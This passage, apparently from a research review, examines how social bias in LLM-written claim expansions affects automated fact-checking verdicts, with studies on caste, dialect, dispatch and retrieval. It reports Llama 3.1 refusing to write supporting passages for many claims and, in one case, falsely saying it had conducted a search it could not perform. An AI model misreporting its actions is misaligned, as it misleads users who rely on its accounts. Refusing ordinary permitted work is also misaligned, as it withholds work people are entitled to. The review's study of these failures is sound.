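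A more surprising error concerned marriages between castes. These are rare in India and many families disapprove of them, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote about them often, usually with themes of love and acceptance. Seth and colleagues think it may have chosen the bride's and groom's castes separately. If three caste groups have shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance of a mixed couple would then be

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃)

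With invented shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, this comes to about 65%. The rates in the stories were mostly close to the formula's prediction for each state. The stories paint a kinder picture than reality, but they could still hurt people. A model that depicts mixed marriages as common and welcome may treat a claim that relatives threatened a mixed couple as less plausible.

An editor who reads one expansion at a time is unlikely to notice an omission. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for comparing hundreds of continuations at once. The tool changes one word in a prompt, for example by replacing "she" with men's names from a list, and has the model continue each version many times. It then merges continuations with similar grammar into a tree that shows the probability of each branch. In case studies with the old GPT-2 XL and the newer Apertus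 models, the trees revealed biases in less likely branches that a reader would have missed by looking only at the most likely answer. HerO samples several passages for each claim, so its passages can also come from less likely branches.

### Giving people different emotions

Two expansions can agree on the facts but describe people's feelings differently. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) tested four small models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They told each model to pretend to be a person of a certain age, race and gender, such as a 25-year-old Black man, and to rate that person's reaction to a headline on six scales. One scale offered "calm", "neutral" and "angry". They used 12 personas and 600 fact-checked headlines, half of them false, and showed each headline once without a label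 and once labelled with its verdict. They also varied the order of the answers and discarded ratings that depended on it.

This produced 96 comparisons between Black and White personas, one for each combination of model, scale and type of headline. The difference was statistically significant in 84, and in 82 of those the model gave the Black personas more negative emotions. The odds of a more positive rating were typically about 0.6 times as high for Black personas as for White personas. If White personas had a 50% chance of such a rating, Black personas would have about a 37% chance. Some of the largest gaps were in anger.

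The gap was about the same size on headlines unrelated to race, immigration or policing. This suggests that the models associate Black people with negative emotions in general, rather than only imagining Black readers as more troubled by news about racism.

The study has limited relevance to claim expansion, even though it used fact-checked headlines. AlDahoul and colleagues changed the identity of an imaginary reader but not the people in the headlines, so the results don't show how a model would describe a Black person in a claim. The models also chose from fixed answers instead of writing text.

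The closest parallel is in how models infer intent. If a name or turn of phrase led a model to treat the author of a post as Black, its expansion might describe the post's purpose as angrier. "The author wants people to turn on the police" invites more suspicion than "The author wants people to know about the arrest." This is speculation, and it depends on the system giving the model some clue to the author's identity, which a short claim often lacks.

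Telling the models the verdict did not reliably close the gap. After a "false" label, the gap grew on five of the six scales for GPT-5.4 mini and on three for Nemotron. For Claude it narrowed or reversed, which accounts for both exceptions among the 84 results. However, nearly all of Claude's ratings were positive with that label, which left little room for a difference. A system could therefore reach the right verdict and still describe people in a biased way when explaining it.

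### Filling gaps in unclear reports

A vague report leaves more for a model to guess. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of 15 invented emergency calls and asked how urgently the police should respond, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialist response). Each call had two versions that differed in one detail. Depending on the call, this was a sign that someone was Muslim, a person's gender, or the caller's description of a suspect as a Black man. Every model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

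When a call described violence in progress, the added detail changed the average rating by only 0.015 points. In less clear situations, such as a man standing near a monument with a backpack, the average change was 0.207 points, equivalent to moving about one call in five by a whole level. All 34 shifts of half a point or more came from unclear calls.

The contrast between the two groups of calls may be weaker than it looks, because Guey and colleagues appear to have formed the groups after seeing which calls produced bias. The instructions also told the models to give level 4 to violence in progress, so those calls had an obvious answer. This largely fits the finding that models used the person's identity when the instructions and the facts didn't settle which level to give.

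The bias didn't always follow the stereotype. In English, a sign that the man was Muslim raised the urgency by 0.39 points for an abandoned bag at a subway station but lowered it by 0.23 for the man near the monument. When a caller who had been followed home described the man as Black, the response was 0.22 points less urgent. Perhaps training against racial bias had made some models overcorrect. If so, the overcorrection would harm the caller, who might also be Black.

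Vague claims could leave the same room for bias. "A man left a bag at Harwick station and ran" could be about a bomber or someone late for a train, and a model that writes a hypothetical document may have to pick one. "A court convicted a man of planting a bomb at Harwick station" leaves the model much less to fill in. If the pattern in the emergency calls also holds for claims, giving the man a Muslim name would change the first expansion more than the second.

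These effects may not carry over fully to claim expansions. The models had to choose one of five levels and could not answer that a call was unclear, whereas an expansion can leave a question open, and HerO's eight passages can cover several possibilities. Because the effects ran in both directions, vague claims might also lead to inconsistent treatment of a group rather than a steady slant against it, which averages would hide.

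The language of the claim may also matter. The average gender effect was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English (0.154 points vs. 0.079), while the race effect was about half as large (0.055 vs. 0.109). English-only tests of a multilingual system would therefore be a poor guide to its biases in other languages.

### Reacting to dialect

A post can reveal its author's background without naming any group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) asked language models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When a prompt mentioned African Americans openly, the models described them in comparatively positive terms. Training on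 human feedback, a common way to make models more polite, did not remove the hidden prejudice and could widen the gap between it and the views the models expressed openly.

A test that only changes the group named in a claim would therefore miss this bias. Comparing two dialects also can't easily show whether the models were reacting to the speakers' race or to the low prestige of their dialect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports on a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that was designed to separate the two by comparing Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The two Nigerian varieties differ in prestige, but race can't easily explain a difference in how the models treat them.

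Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They tested how strongly ten models with publicly available weights associated the writer with words such as "trustworthy" or "shady". The setting was housing, and the writer was a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes. Orji says that the cause must be the dialect, since the meaning stays the same. A model might be reacting to unfamiliar wording rather than to the sort of person it associates with that wording, but the writer would be at a disadvantage either way.

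These decisions about character are only loosely related to claim expansion, and would matter most where a model judges the purpose or credibility of a post. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) studied a more closely related task, how models continue a text. Six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters systematically preferred to continue in Standard American English, even when the preceding text was in African American English.

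Rewriting a claim in another dialect can change its meaning. In African American English, "they be turning people away at that clinic" means that the clinic regularly turns people away. A model that rewrote this in standard English as "they are turning people away at that clinic" would make it sound like a claim about today. The system might then refute it with evidence that the clinic saw everyone who came that morning. The person who wrote the claim would be wrongly flagged for something they hadn't said, and the expansion would contain no offensive words.

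Models may also distort the feeling behind a post. *Dialect vs Demographics*, a 2026 paper on how models respond to dialect, cites earlier work in which models "routinely distort the user's original sentiment" when the user writes in African American English. An expansion without this distortion could still be of lower quality. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave less accurate answers and simpler reasoning when a prompt was in African American English. *DIA-HARM* (2026) found that dialect can also make disinformation harder for software to detect.

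Subtler differences in wording might have similar effects. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots produced less polished workplace writing when the prompt used language more common among women. The task was very different from fact-checking, but the finding suggests that a model can treat writers differently even when none of them uses a distinct dialect.

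### Whether newer models are less biased

Newer models do better on some tests. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, asked 12 models whether scenarios containing a social bias were biased. In some scenarios, someone uses a stereotype to answer a question that the text doesn't answer, and a model expanding a claim could make the same mistake. GPT-3.5 wrongly called about 23% of the scenarios unbiased, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o and 3% for DeepSeek-R1.

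But every scenario in the test was biased, so a model that called everything biased would have got a perfect score. Some of the low error rates may therefore reflect the excessive caution that Kotek and colleagues observed. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a tiny model, did better than GPT-4o overall. The slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B missed 0.1% of the scenarios in one dataset and 20% in another. These results seem to reflect the design of the test more than an understanding of stereotypes.

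The models also missed more biases when the question sounded harmless. They were better at noticing a stereotype in an answer to "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" than in an answer about who was helping the other person learn to use it. This matters for claim expansion because hypothetical documents imitate the neutral tone of a fact-check. A sentence such as "Schools often report that Roma parents leave places unclaimed" contains no insult, so a model asked to check its own work might miss the stereotype.

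Models can also recognise a bias more easily than they can avoid it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, notes that many models "designed to be explicitly unbiased" still show implicit bias, meaning that they associate social groups with particular ideas when tested indirectly. As its title indicates, reasoning before answering reduces some of this bias. AlDahoul and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, so their results may overstate the bias of the same models in normal use.

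Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Guey and colleagues tested 11 models, including large commercial ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude had the second-highest average bias. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, about an eighth of the highest, so the choice of model matters a great deal. None of the studies with measured results tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may do better. Overall, crude stereotypes seem to have become less common, while biases that depend on vague facts, dialect or repeated omissions have proved more persistent.

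Progress in the best models helps only if fact-checking systems use them, and several of the most closely studied systems rely on older or cheaper models. HerO, for example, uses Llama 3.1. Liu and Chu tested two versions of Llama 3.1, which missed 22% and 33% of the biased scenarios. The larger version did not do meaningfully better than GPT-3.5, and the smaller one had the worst score of all 12 models.

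## How a biased expansion changes the evidence and the verdict

A stereotype in a claim expansion affects the verdict only if a later step uses it. The expansion may influence the search, the verdict step may treat it as evidence, or the system may check it in place of the original claim. If the model instead refuses to write the expansion, the search has less text to use.

### Steering the search

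An expansion that steers the search can cause a false flag or a missed flag. In the Eastfield example, the added sentence pulled the search towards truancy, and the likely error was a false flag. With the false rumour about Roma children and measles, a hypothetical document that agrees with the rumour might lead the search to real articles about low vaccination rates in Roma communities. These articles wouldn't mention Eastfield, but a verdict model could still treat them as support for the rumour, resulting in a missed flag.

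*A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that an invented passage with false facts can still help the search if it resembles the right document. This is reasonable for a wrong date or a made-up budget cut. A stereotype is a harder case because it can change the subject of the passage, and the search then retrieves documents about the new subject.

The survey also says that invented passages work best when the model doesn't know the answer, but the leakage test by Yoon and colleagues suggests the opposite. Expansion is therefore weak on unfamiliar subjects, and it is also weak on ambiguous names. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested searches for names that several people, places or things share. With one widely used search model, adding a model-written passage cut the share of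 relevant documents in the top 100 by 17 percentage points for names with two or three meanings, and by 25.5 points for names with four or more. With BM25, the word-matching formula, the share hardly changed. The expansions worked best for the meanings with the most page views on Wikipedia. A small community's school, charity or place of worship will often be less famous than others with the same name. If a big city also had an Eastfield primary school, the model might well write about that one instead.

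Keeping the original claim in the query probably limits the damage. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, gave six search models pairs of documents that contained the same fact but differed in one of four superficial features, such as length or how early the fact appeared. Across the 24 combinations of model and feature, the plain query produced a significant preference in 21, a hypothetical document alone in 20, and the query and document together in 16. None of the features concerned social groups. HerO also keeps the claim, but gives it only a ninth of the weight when it reorders results by meaning.

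*Refairmulate* (Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on social bias in query wording. The researchers took web searches that mention no gender, such as "healthy breakfast ideas", had a model reword each one in several ways, and measured the gendered language in the top ten results. In the largest of their three collections, with 321,604 pairs of queries, the average score on one measure fell from 0.224 for the original wording to 0.053 for the new one. They had picked the best rewording of each query, so the figures don't show the effect of an ordinary one, but they do show that wording alone can change which gender dominates the results. According to Le and colleagues, most rewriting methods ignore this and aim only for relevance.

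### An experiment with slanted passages

Bakke and Heggelund traced the effect of deliberately slanted passages through HerO to its verdicts. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 throughout, whereas the original HerO used the 70-billion version for the passages and the verdict. They also kept 5,000 sentences after the word-matching step instead of 10,000. For each of 500 AVeriTeC claims, the model wrote eight passages supporting the claim, eight refuting it and eight giving a balanced account. Another run used HerO's standard prompt, which lets the model choose a side. The later steps were identical in every run.

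To compare the evidence, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between the evidence lists was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting runs and 0.56 for the refuting and balanced runs. Two lists of ten sentences share about six sentences at a similarity of 0.42 and about seven at 0.56, so the lists differed less than Bakke and Heggelund suggest when they describe about half the evidence as unique to each slant. The order also changed. The rank correlation between the supporting and refuting runs was 0.48, which means that about three in four pairs of shared sentences kept the same order.

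The verdicts changed much less. The table's first row gives the share of claims with each label, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims for which a system both reaches the right verdict and finds evidence close enough to the annotators'.

| Passages | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
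| Standard prompt | 28.4% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.518 |
| Supporting | +4.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.480 |
| Refuting | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.8 | 0.490 |
| Balanced | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | 0.522 |

Supporting passages turned a net 20 claims from "refuted" to "supported". Such a change would leave a false claim unflagged or remove a mistaken flag from a true one. The lower score suggests that the slant did more harm than good.

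The refuting run shows that label totals can stay nearly the same while results for individual claims change. Its label counts differ from the standard run's by only four claims, but its score is 2.8 points lower, equivalent to about 14 claims. At least that many claims therefore lost a correct, well-supported verdict. Some may have kept the right label but with poorer evidence, though average evidence quality was the same in both runs.

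Bakke and Heggelund also traced one false claim, that the American politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud. In fact, the Justice Department had sued a hospice company that Gaetz's father helped to found, years after the company was sold. The label was "not enough evidence" in the standard run, "conflicting evidence" in the supporting run, and "refuted", which was correct, in the refuting and balanced runs. Only the refuting run's first four results included a sentence saying that the case concerned the father's former company and that he wasn't a defendant. The balanced run reached the right label for a bad reason, that the company was sold before the fraud started. Its own top result dated the alleged fraud to a time when Gaetz's father still worked there.

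The experiment varied the passages' stance but not the social group in the claim. A passage that says Gaetz was involved and one that denies it are both about Gaetz and hospice fraud, so they should retrieve similar articles. A stereotype that changes the passage's topic from admissions to truancy could change the retrieved articles more. But Bakke and Heggelund slanted the prompts for every claim, while stereotypes would appear in only some expansions. It's hard to say which difference matters more.

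### Why the verdicts changed so little

Bakke and Heggelund offer two explanations: the verdict step may depend on a few key sentences that every run finds, or the sentences that differ may have much the same meaning. The Gaetz example partly supports the first, because two of the main sentences about the lawsuit appeared in all four runs. HerO's design also helps, since the verdict model never receives the invented passages. In the supporting run, those passages named made-up companies such as "Gelinas Hospice Care", but the retrieved evidence was about the real one, VITAS.

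A less reassuring explanation is that the verdict model may respond little to evidence. It refuted about two-thirds of the claims in every run and rarely labelled the evidence insufficient. A model that leaned towards "refuted" regardless of the evidence could produce verdicts just as stable as those of a model that used the evidence well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to deliberately change the evidence while keeping the claim fixed.

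The type of claim probably matters as well. Every run drew heavily on major news outlets, and a story about a congressman usually has plenty of coverage, so even a poor query will find some of it. The Eastfield claim might have only one relevant record, and if the search misses it, no other result can replace it. Stable verdicts on AVeriTeC are therefore weak evidence that verdicts on claims about small communities would also be stable.

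Tests outside fact-checking have had mixed results on how much a change in the evidence affects the output. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. In *Towards FairRAG* (2026), the balance of groups in the output closely followed the balance in the retrieved documents, whichever ranking method the system used. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a weaker link. They asked questions to which a man and a woman were both correct answers and recorded which one the system chose when it named only one. The search was better at finding the woman's Wikipedia article on eight of nine topics, but the system favoured the man on four.

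Their results also show why an overall average can mislead. The preference for men over women averaged −0.0004 across the nine topics, which is almost perfect balance, because some topics favoured men and others favoured women. The average size of the preference within a topic, regardless of direction, was 0.0175. These gaps are small, but an audit that checked only the overall average would have missed them.

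Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added a cue about race, gender, sexual orientation or age to a text and asked three small models whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The system first retrieved four online comments as context. In 28.5% of 2,100 comparisons, the cue changed how many of those comments were toxic. The final label changed in 18% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model. Cues about race caused nearly half of the changes, though that share depends partly on how many of the 21 cues concerned race. The figures probably overstate the social bias, because any added words might have changed some results and the study didn't test irrelevant ones such as "tall". They still suggest that not every system that retrieves evidence gives verdicts as stable as HerO's.

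### When the model refuses

Llama 3.1 refused to argue for claims far more often than against them. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when Bakke and Heggelund asked for supporting passages, but for only two when they asked for refuting ones. For the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, its entire supporting "passage" was "I can't assist you with that request."

Such a sentence contains nothing about the claim but still takes one of the eight places in the search query. That leaves fewer passages that could lead to supporting evidence, which makes a false flag more likely if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the refusal may make a missed flag less likely. For example, a passage defending the false 5G claim might only have retrieved conspiracy theories.

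The risk for minorities would come from true claims that sound dangerous to repeat. A model might refuse to write an article supporting the claim that a school turned away Roma families, because the topic is ethnic discrimination, but agree to write one dismissing it. Whether this happens is unknown. Bakke and Heggelund didn't separate refusals by the truth of the claim or by the group it concerned. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which could miss some refusals and count a few ordinary sentences as refusals.

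They suspect that refusals give the system a negative bias. The effect on their own verdicts can't have been very large, since the supporting run had nearly all the refusals and still produced more "supported" verdicts than any other run, perhaps partly because refusals seldom affected all eight passages for a claim. The model refused to write 214 of the 4,000 supporting passages, an average of about 2.3 out of eight for each affected claim.

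HerO's standard prompt led to refusals for only five claims, so refusals are a minor problem for the current system. They could be a serious problem for a system that tries to be fair by asking for passages on both sides, because the model might refuse to write some of the passages in favour of a sensitive claim.

### Reading the expansion as evidence

In some designs, the model's own text goes straight to the verdict step. Bakke and Heggelund tested an extreme version of this, with no search, in a separate experiment. Llama 3.1 wrote three questions about each claim, answered them from its parametric knowledge and then gave a verdict. The verdict was "not enough evidence" for 235 of the 500 claims, compared with 12 for HerO with retrieval. The two methods gave the same verdict on only 31% of claims.

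When the model refuted a claim from memory, HerO usually agreed (108 of 133 times). When the model supported one, the published rates imply that HerO agreed only about 38 of 99 times. Retrieval clearly changed many verdicts, although part of the difference may come from HerO's separate verdict model.

One of the claims was that Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple advert. A search by HerO 2, the later version by Yoon and colleagues, found that the letter was a spoof from a satirical website. Llama 3.1, working from memory, wrote that it had found no credible source "after conducting a thorough search", although it had no means of searching. It then answered "not enough evidence", which could let the false claim pass. A supporting passage from the other experiment cited a biography of Jobs as evidence that Apple had approached Connery. That passage is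 fairly harmless as a search query because it contains the right names, but a verdict model that read it as evidence might well have treated it as true.

Other models could be less cautious. Bakke and Heggelund mention earlier research in which ChatGPT 3.5, also working from memory, declined to give a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims. A model like that would turn more of its assumptions into definite labels, so it would wrongly flag more claims and also miss more that should be flagged.

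Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, provide better evidence on stereotypes. They gave 16 models questions about people from different social groups, along with ten retrieved sentences. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers measured bias as

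100 × (s − c) / n

where s is the number of answers that fit a stereotype, c is the number that go against it, and n is the number of questions. A score of zero means that neither kind of answer was more common.

When the retrieved sentences expressed stereotypes, gender bias rose in all 16 models. GPT-3.5's score rose from 5.2 to 14.5, and the reasoning model o4-mini's from 2.1 to 9.7. The largest model, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, went from almost no bias (−0.5) to 12.2. Three retrieved sentences were enough to raise bias sharply. A model that seems fair when tested without retrieved text can therefore become biased once stereotyped text appears in its prompt.

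The effect was usually much smaller when the text answered the question. When it said that the man was taking notes, stereotyped sentences moved the large Qwen model's score only from 1.2 to −0.5. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with its score moving from −9.3 to 7.1. These were multiple-choice questions, and many of the retrieved sentences were crude generalisations, such as "women don't know how to drive". An expansion would normally be subtler and supply only part of what the verdict model reads.

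This suggests that an expansion matters most when there is little evidence about the claim itself. It can lead to a false flag if the stereotype contradicts the claim, or a missed flag if the stereotype fits it. For example, "Roma parents leave places unclaimed" makes the Eastfield post look false, while a sentence about low vaccination rates makes the measles rumour look true.

It also limits how reassuring HerO is. Retrieval can correct a biased expansion if it finds clear evidence and the system then discards the expansion. In a design that keeps the expansion in the prompt, such as TRACER, the evidence must also outweigh the expansion.

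### Checking a stronger claim

An expansion can also do harm by changing what the system checks. Suppose the model restates the Eastfield post as "Eastfield primary school refuses to admit Roma children." The system finds that the school has a dozen Roma pupils and correctly refutes the new statement. It then labels the original post false, even though the school may have turned away three families that autumn.

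This mostly produces false flags because a stronger claim is harder to support. If S includes everything in the claim C and adds something more, then

P(S) = P(C) × P(the added part is true, given C) ≤ P(C)

In a hypothetical example, a post has a 90% chance of being true, and the part added by the expansion has a 50% chance of being true if the post is. The expanded claim, which asserts both, has a 45% chance of being true. The system therefore checks a claim that is slightly more likely to be false than true, even though what the author wrote was very probably true.

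Weakening a claim has the opposite effect. "Some Roma families did not get places at Eastfield" could be true even if the post had invented the accusation that the school turned them away. The system would mark the mild version as supported and miss the false accusation. Strengthening or weakening a claim matters more for claims about minorities if the model is more likely to turn their complaints into sweeping accusations or vague statements. The earlier evidence on jokes, dialect and excessive caution makes both plausible, but it comes from other tasks.

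Small differences in how strongly a claim is worded can decide a verdict. In the supporting run for the Gaetz claim, the model justified "conflicting evidence" by saying that the company was accused of fraud, whereas the claim said it "stole from dying people which is not the same as fraud". The model may have been too strict. But if an expansion had supplied that phrase, the claim's author would have been judged on the model's choice of words.

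Better retrieval doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. With more evidence about the stronger claim, the system can refute it more confidently, even though nobody made that claim.

### A rough estimate of the gap

A simple model shows how these effects could add up to a difference between groups. Suppose that a stereotype appears in a share q_A of expansions for claims about group A and q_B for group B. The system flags a claim with probability f₁ if the expansion contains a stereotype and f₀ if it doesn't. The flag rate for group A is then

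q_A f₁ + (1 − q_A) f₀ = f₀ + q_A (f₁ − f₀)

The rate for group B has the same form, and subtracting one from the other leaves

gap = (q_A − q_B)(f₁ − f₀)

Suppose stereotypes appear in 30% of the expansions of claims about group A and 10% of those about group B, and the system flags 60% of claims whose expansions contain a stereotype and 20% of the rest. It then flags 32% of the claims about A and 24% of those about B. If all the claims are true, every flag is a mistake.

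All four figures are invented, and 0.4 is probably too high for the effect of a stereotype on a system like HerO. If f₁ − f₀ is instead 0.04, the size of the largest shift in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment, and the stereotype rates stay the same, the gap is only 0.8 percentage points. This is still an illustration, because their figure is the net effect of slanting the passages towards "supported", and a stereotype might have a larger or smaller effect, in either direction. A gap of 0.8 points would be hard to notice in a small test, but on a platform that checked 100,000 true claims about each group, it would mean 800 more false flags for group A.

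The formula assumes that claims about the two groups are equally likely to be true and equally easy to check. It also treats a stereotype as either present or absent, and assumes that the stereotype causes the extra flags. This last assumption fails if vague claims lead to both more stereotypes and more flags. To measure missed flags, one would apply the same formula to false claims and count those the system passes.

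The assumption most likely to fail is that a stereotype has the same effect on both groups. If there is less published evidence about group A, its claims may depend more on the expansion. Suppose that A accounts for 25 of 500 claims and that slanting the expansions changes the verdict on 40% of them, compared with 2% of the other 475. That comes to about 20 verdicts, or four points overall, the same as the largest shift in the experiment. With the same stereotype rates of 30% and 10%, the gap between the groups would be

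0.3 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.118

or nearly 12 points. A four-point average could therefore go with a gap of less than one point or with one about fifteen times as large, depending on which claims changed.

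## Whose claims are selected, misjudged and mislabelled

Researchers don't seem to have measured whose claims a biased expansion changes, but they have compared how well fact-checking tools work for different languages, regions, dialects and communities. Several comparisons found large differences. None isolates the effect of claim expansion, and most involve tools that don't expand claims, so the differences show where minorities may already get worse results but not what expansion adds.

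### What each group is owed

Neumann and colleagues start from Mathiesen's theory of "informational justice", which sets out what a fair system owes to the authors, subjects and audiences of information. They add a fourth role, the source of evidence, meaning anyone whose knowledge could help settle a claim. The table applies the four roles to the Eastfield post.

| Role | At Eastfield | What the system owes them | How it can fail them |
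|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The mother who posts the claim | The same chance as others to be heard | A false flag |
| Subject | The three Roma families | A fair and accurate portrayal | A missed flag on a false rumour about them |
| Audience | Other parents | Information as good as other groups get | Either kind of error |
| Source of evidence | A small Roma newspaper that reported the story | Fair credit for what it knows | A search that ignores its report |

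A system that searches only well-known outlets would never find the newspaper's report, and a commercial search engine might rank the report low because few people visit the site. If the system weights evidence using crowdsourced credibility ratings, raters who have never heard of the newspaper might give it a low score. Neumann and colleagues call this epistemic injustice, which means giving people less credibility than they deserve. It also hurts the post's author, who loses what may be the only evidence in her favour.

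Professional fact-checks are also unevenly spread across regions. Using figures from the Duke Reporters' Lab, Neumann and colleagues count about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 133 in Europe, but only 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. A system that relies on earlier fact-checks therefore has much less material for checking a claim from Lagos or Dhaka.

These roles also determine which errors to compare. The most useful figure for authors is the share of their true claims that the system flags, and for subjects it is the share of false claims about them that the system misses. Most of the studies below report something close to overall accuracy, which combines the two.

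### Which claims get checked

Only claims selected for fact-checking reach the expansion step. The fact-checking site Snopes says it covers whatever the most readers are asking about. Neumann and colleagues point out that a criterion like this excludes most rumours that circulate only within a minority group, however harmful they are.

Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, used a simulation to test whether more diverse training data would solve this problem. They divided a real network of Twitter followers into a majority community with about 75% of the users, a minority community and a small community of experts. The simulated users posted true and false claims about two topics, one more important to the majority and the other to the minority. The researchers suggest labour law for citizens and labour law for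 immigrants as a possible example.

Halfway through each run, a model began recommending claims to fact-checkers, who removed the false ones from the network. The researchers varied how they sampled claims for the model's training data, who labelled those claims as worth checking, and how the fact-checkers used the recommendations. They measured benefit as how much users' beliefs improved compared with a run without fact-checking, giving more weight to the topic that mattered more to each user. The disparity ratio is the average benefit to the majority divided by the average benefit to the minority, so a ratio of 1 means both groups benefited equally.

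| What changed | Option | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training claims | Most viral overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Most viral in each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Labellers | Random users | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| | Equal numbers from each community | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | The best-informed community | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
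| Fact-checkers' choice | Top recommendations overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| | Top recommendations for each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

When the researchers sampled training data equally from each community, the minority's benefit rose by 0.004 and the majority's by 0.017. The minority gained but fell further behind the majority, so whether this counts as progress depends on whether the aim is to reduce harm or to treat groups equally.

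A likely reason is that the model multiplied a claim's predicted check-worthiness by its predicted readership. Suppose a rumour about immigrant workers scores 0.9 for check-worthiness and reaches 200 people per post, while a rumour about citizens scores 0.5 and reaches 600. Their final scores are 180 and 300, so the rumour about citizens still ranks first. Fairer labels can raise the 0.9 slightly, but they don't change the size of the community that reads the rumour.

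Having fact-checkers take the top claims from each topic avoids this competition. It raised the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022 and cut the disparity ratio from 1.94 to 1.32, but it also reduced the average benefit across the whole network by about a sixth.

The result for the best-informed labellers looks even better for the minority, but is harder to trust. As printed, the paper's labelling rule makes well-informed users the least likely to mark a false claim as worth checking, the opposite of what one would expect. This may be a mistake in the formula.

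Neumann and Wolczynski present their results as a way to rank the options, not as estimates for a real platform. They also assume that each claim's topic is known, whereas a real system would have to infer it and could make biased errors. The simulation doesn't use claim expansion, because its model scores claims by how they spread and doesn't process their text. A real system that used expansions to judge check-worthiness could still have the same problem with readership.

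### Finding an earlier fact-check

Even when a system selects a minority's claim, it may match the claim to a fact-check about something else. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) searched a multilingual collection of fact-checked claims for matches to 1,239 social media posts. The better of their two search models ranked a correct match first for only 38.8% of posts, although it ranked one in the top 20 for 88.5%.

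COVID-19 and vaccines accounted for 23.0% of the posts but 49.5% of the retrieved claims, while politics accounted for 22.4% of the posts and 8.7% of the claims. This skew may come partly from the collection, since fact-checkers wrote a great deal about COVID-19. But some results had nothing to do with any topic. The most frequent first result, which came up for 12 posts, was a fragment of computer code included in the collection by mistake.

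For the false rumour that Roma children brought measles to Eastfield, such a search might return a famous fact-check about vaccines. A system that accepted the match would give the rumour a verdict on a different claim. It couldn't use the similarity score to filter out wrong matches, because they often scored as high as correct ones. Using a language model to judge the relevance of each match worked better, and the best of three models raised the share of correct first results to 63.1%.

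Vykopal and colleagues searched with the posts themselves, without expansions, and grouped the results by topic rather than by social group. Their experiment therefore can't show whether expansion would have reduced or increased the skew towards popular subjects. It could do either, depending on whether the hypothetical documents stayed close to events in Eastfield or gave general facts about measles.

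They also had six language models judge whether posts and fact-checks matched, in 20 languages. Writing the prompt in the post's language instead of English lowered macro-F1 by 4.0 points on average when the prompt contained only a brief question, but raised it by 2.0 points when the prompt also explained the task. Across all prompts, the difference was only half a point. However, this comparison tests the effect of the instructions' language, and a model could follow Polish and English instructions equally well but still be worse at judging Polish posts.

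### Languages and regions

Comparisons of the claims themselves found larger gaps. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, asked nine language models about 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. The models could answer "true" or "false" or avoid a definite verdict. The researchers measured how often a model committed itself and how often it was then right:

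certainty rate = definite verdicts / all claims

selective accuracy = correct definite verdicts / definite verdicts

The regional comparison used 1,000 claims about the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 1,000 about the Global South, with the same balance of true and false claims in each set. Selective accuracy was between 6.2% and 12.1% lower for the South in five of the models. GPT-4o's was 3.9% lower, which was not statistically significant.

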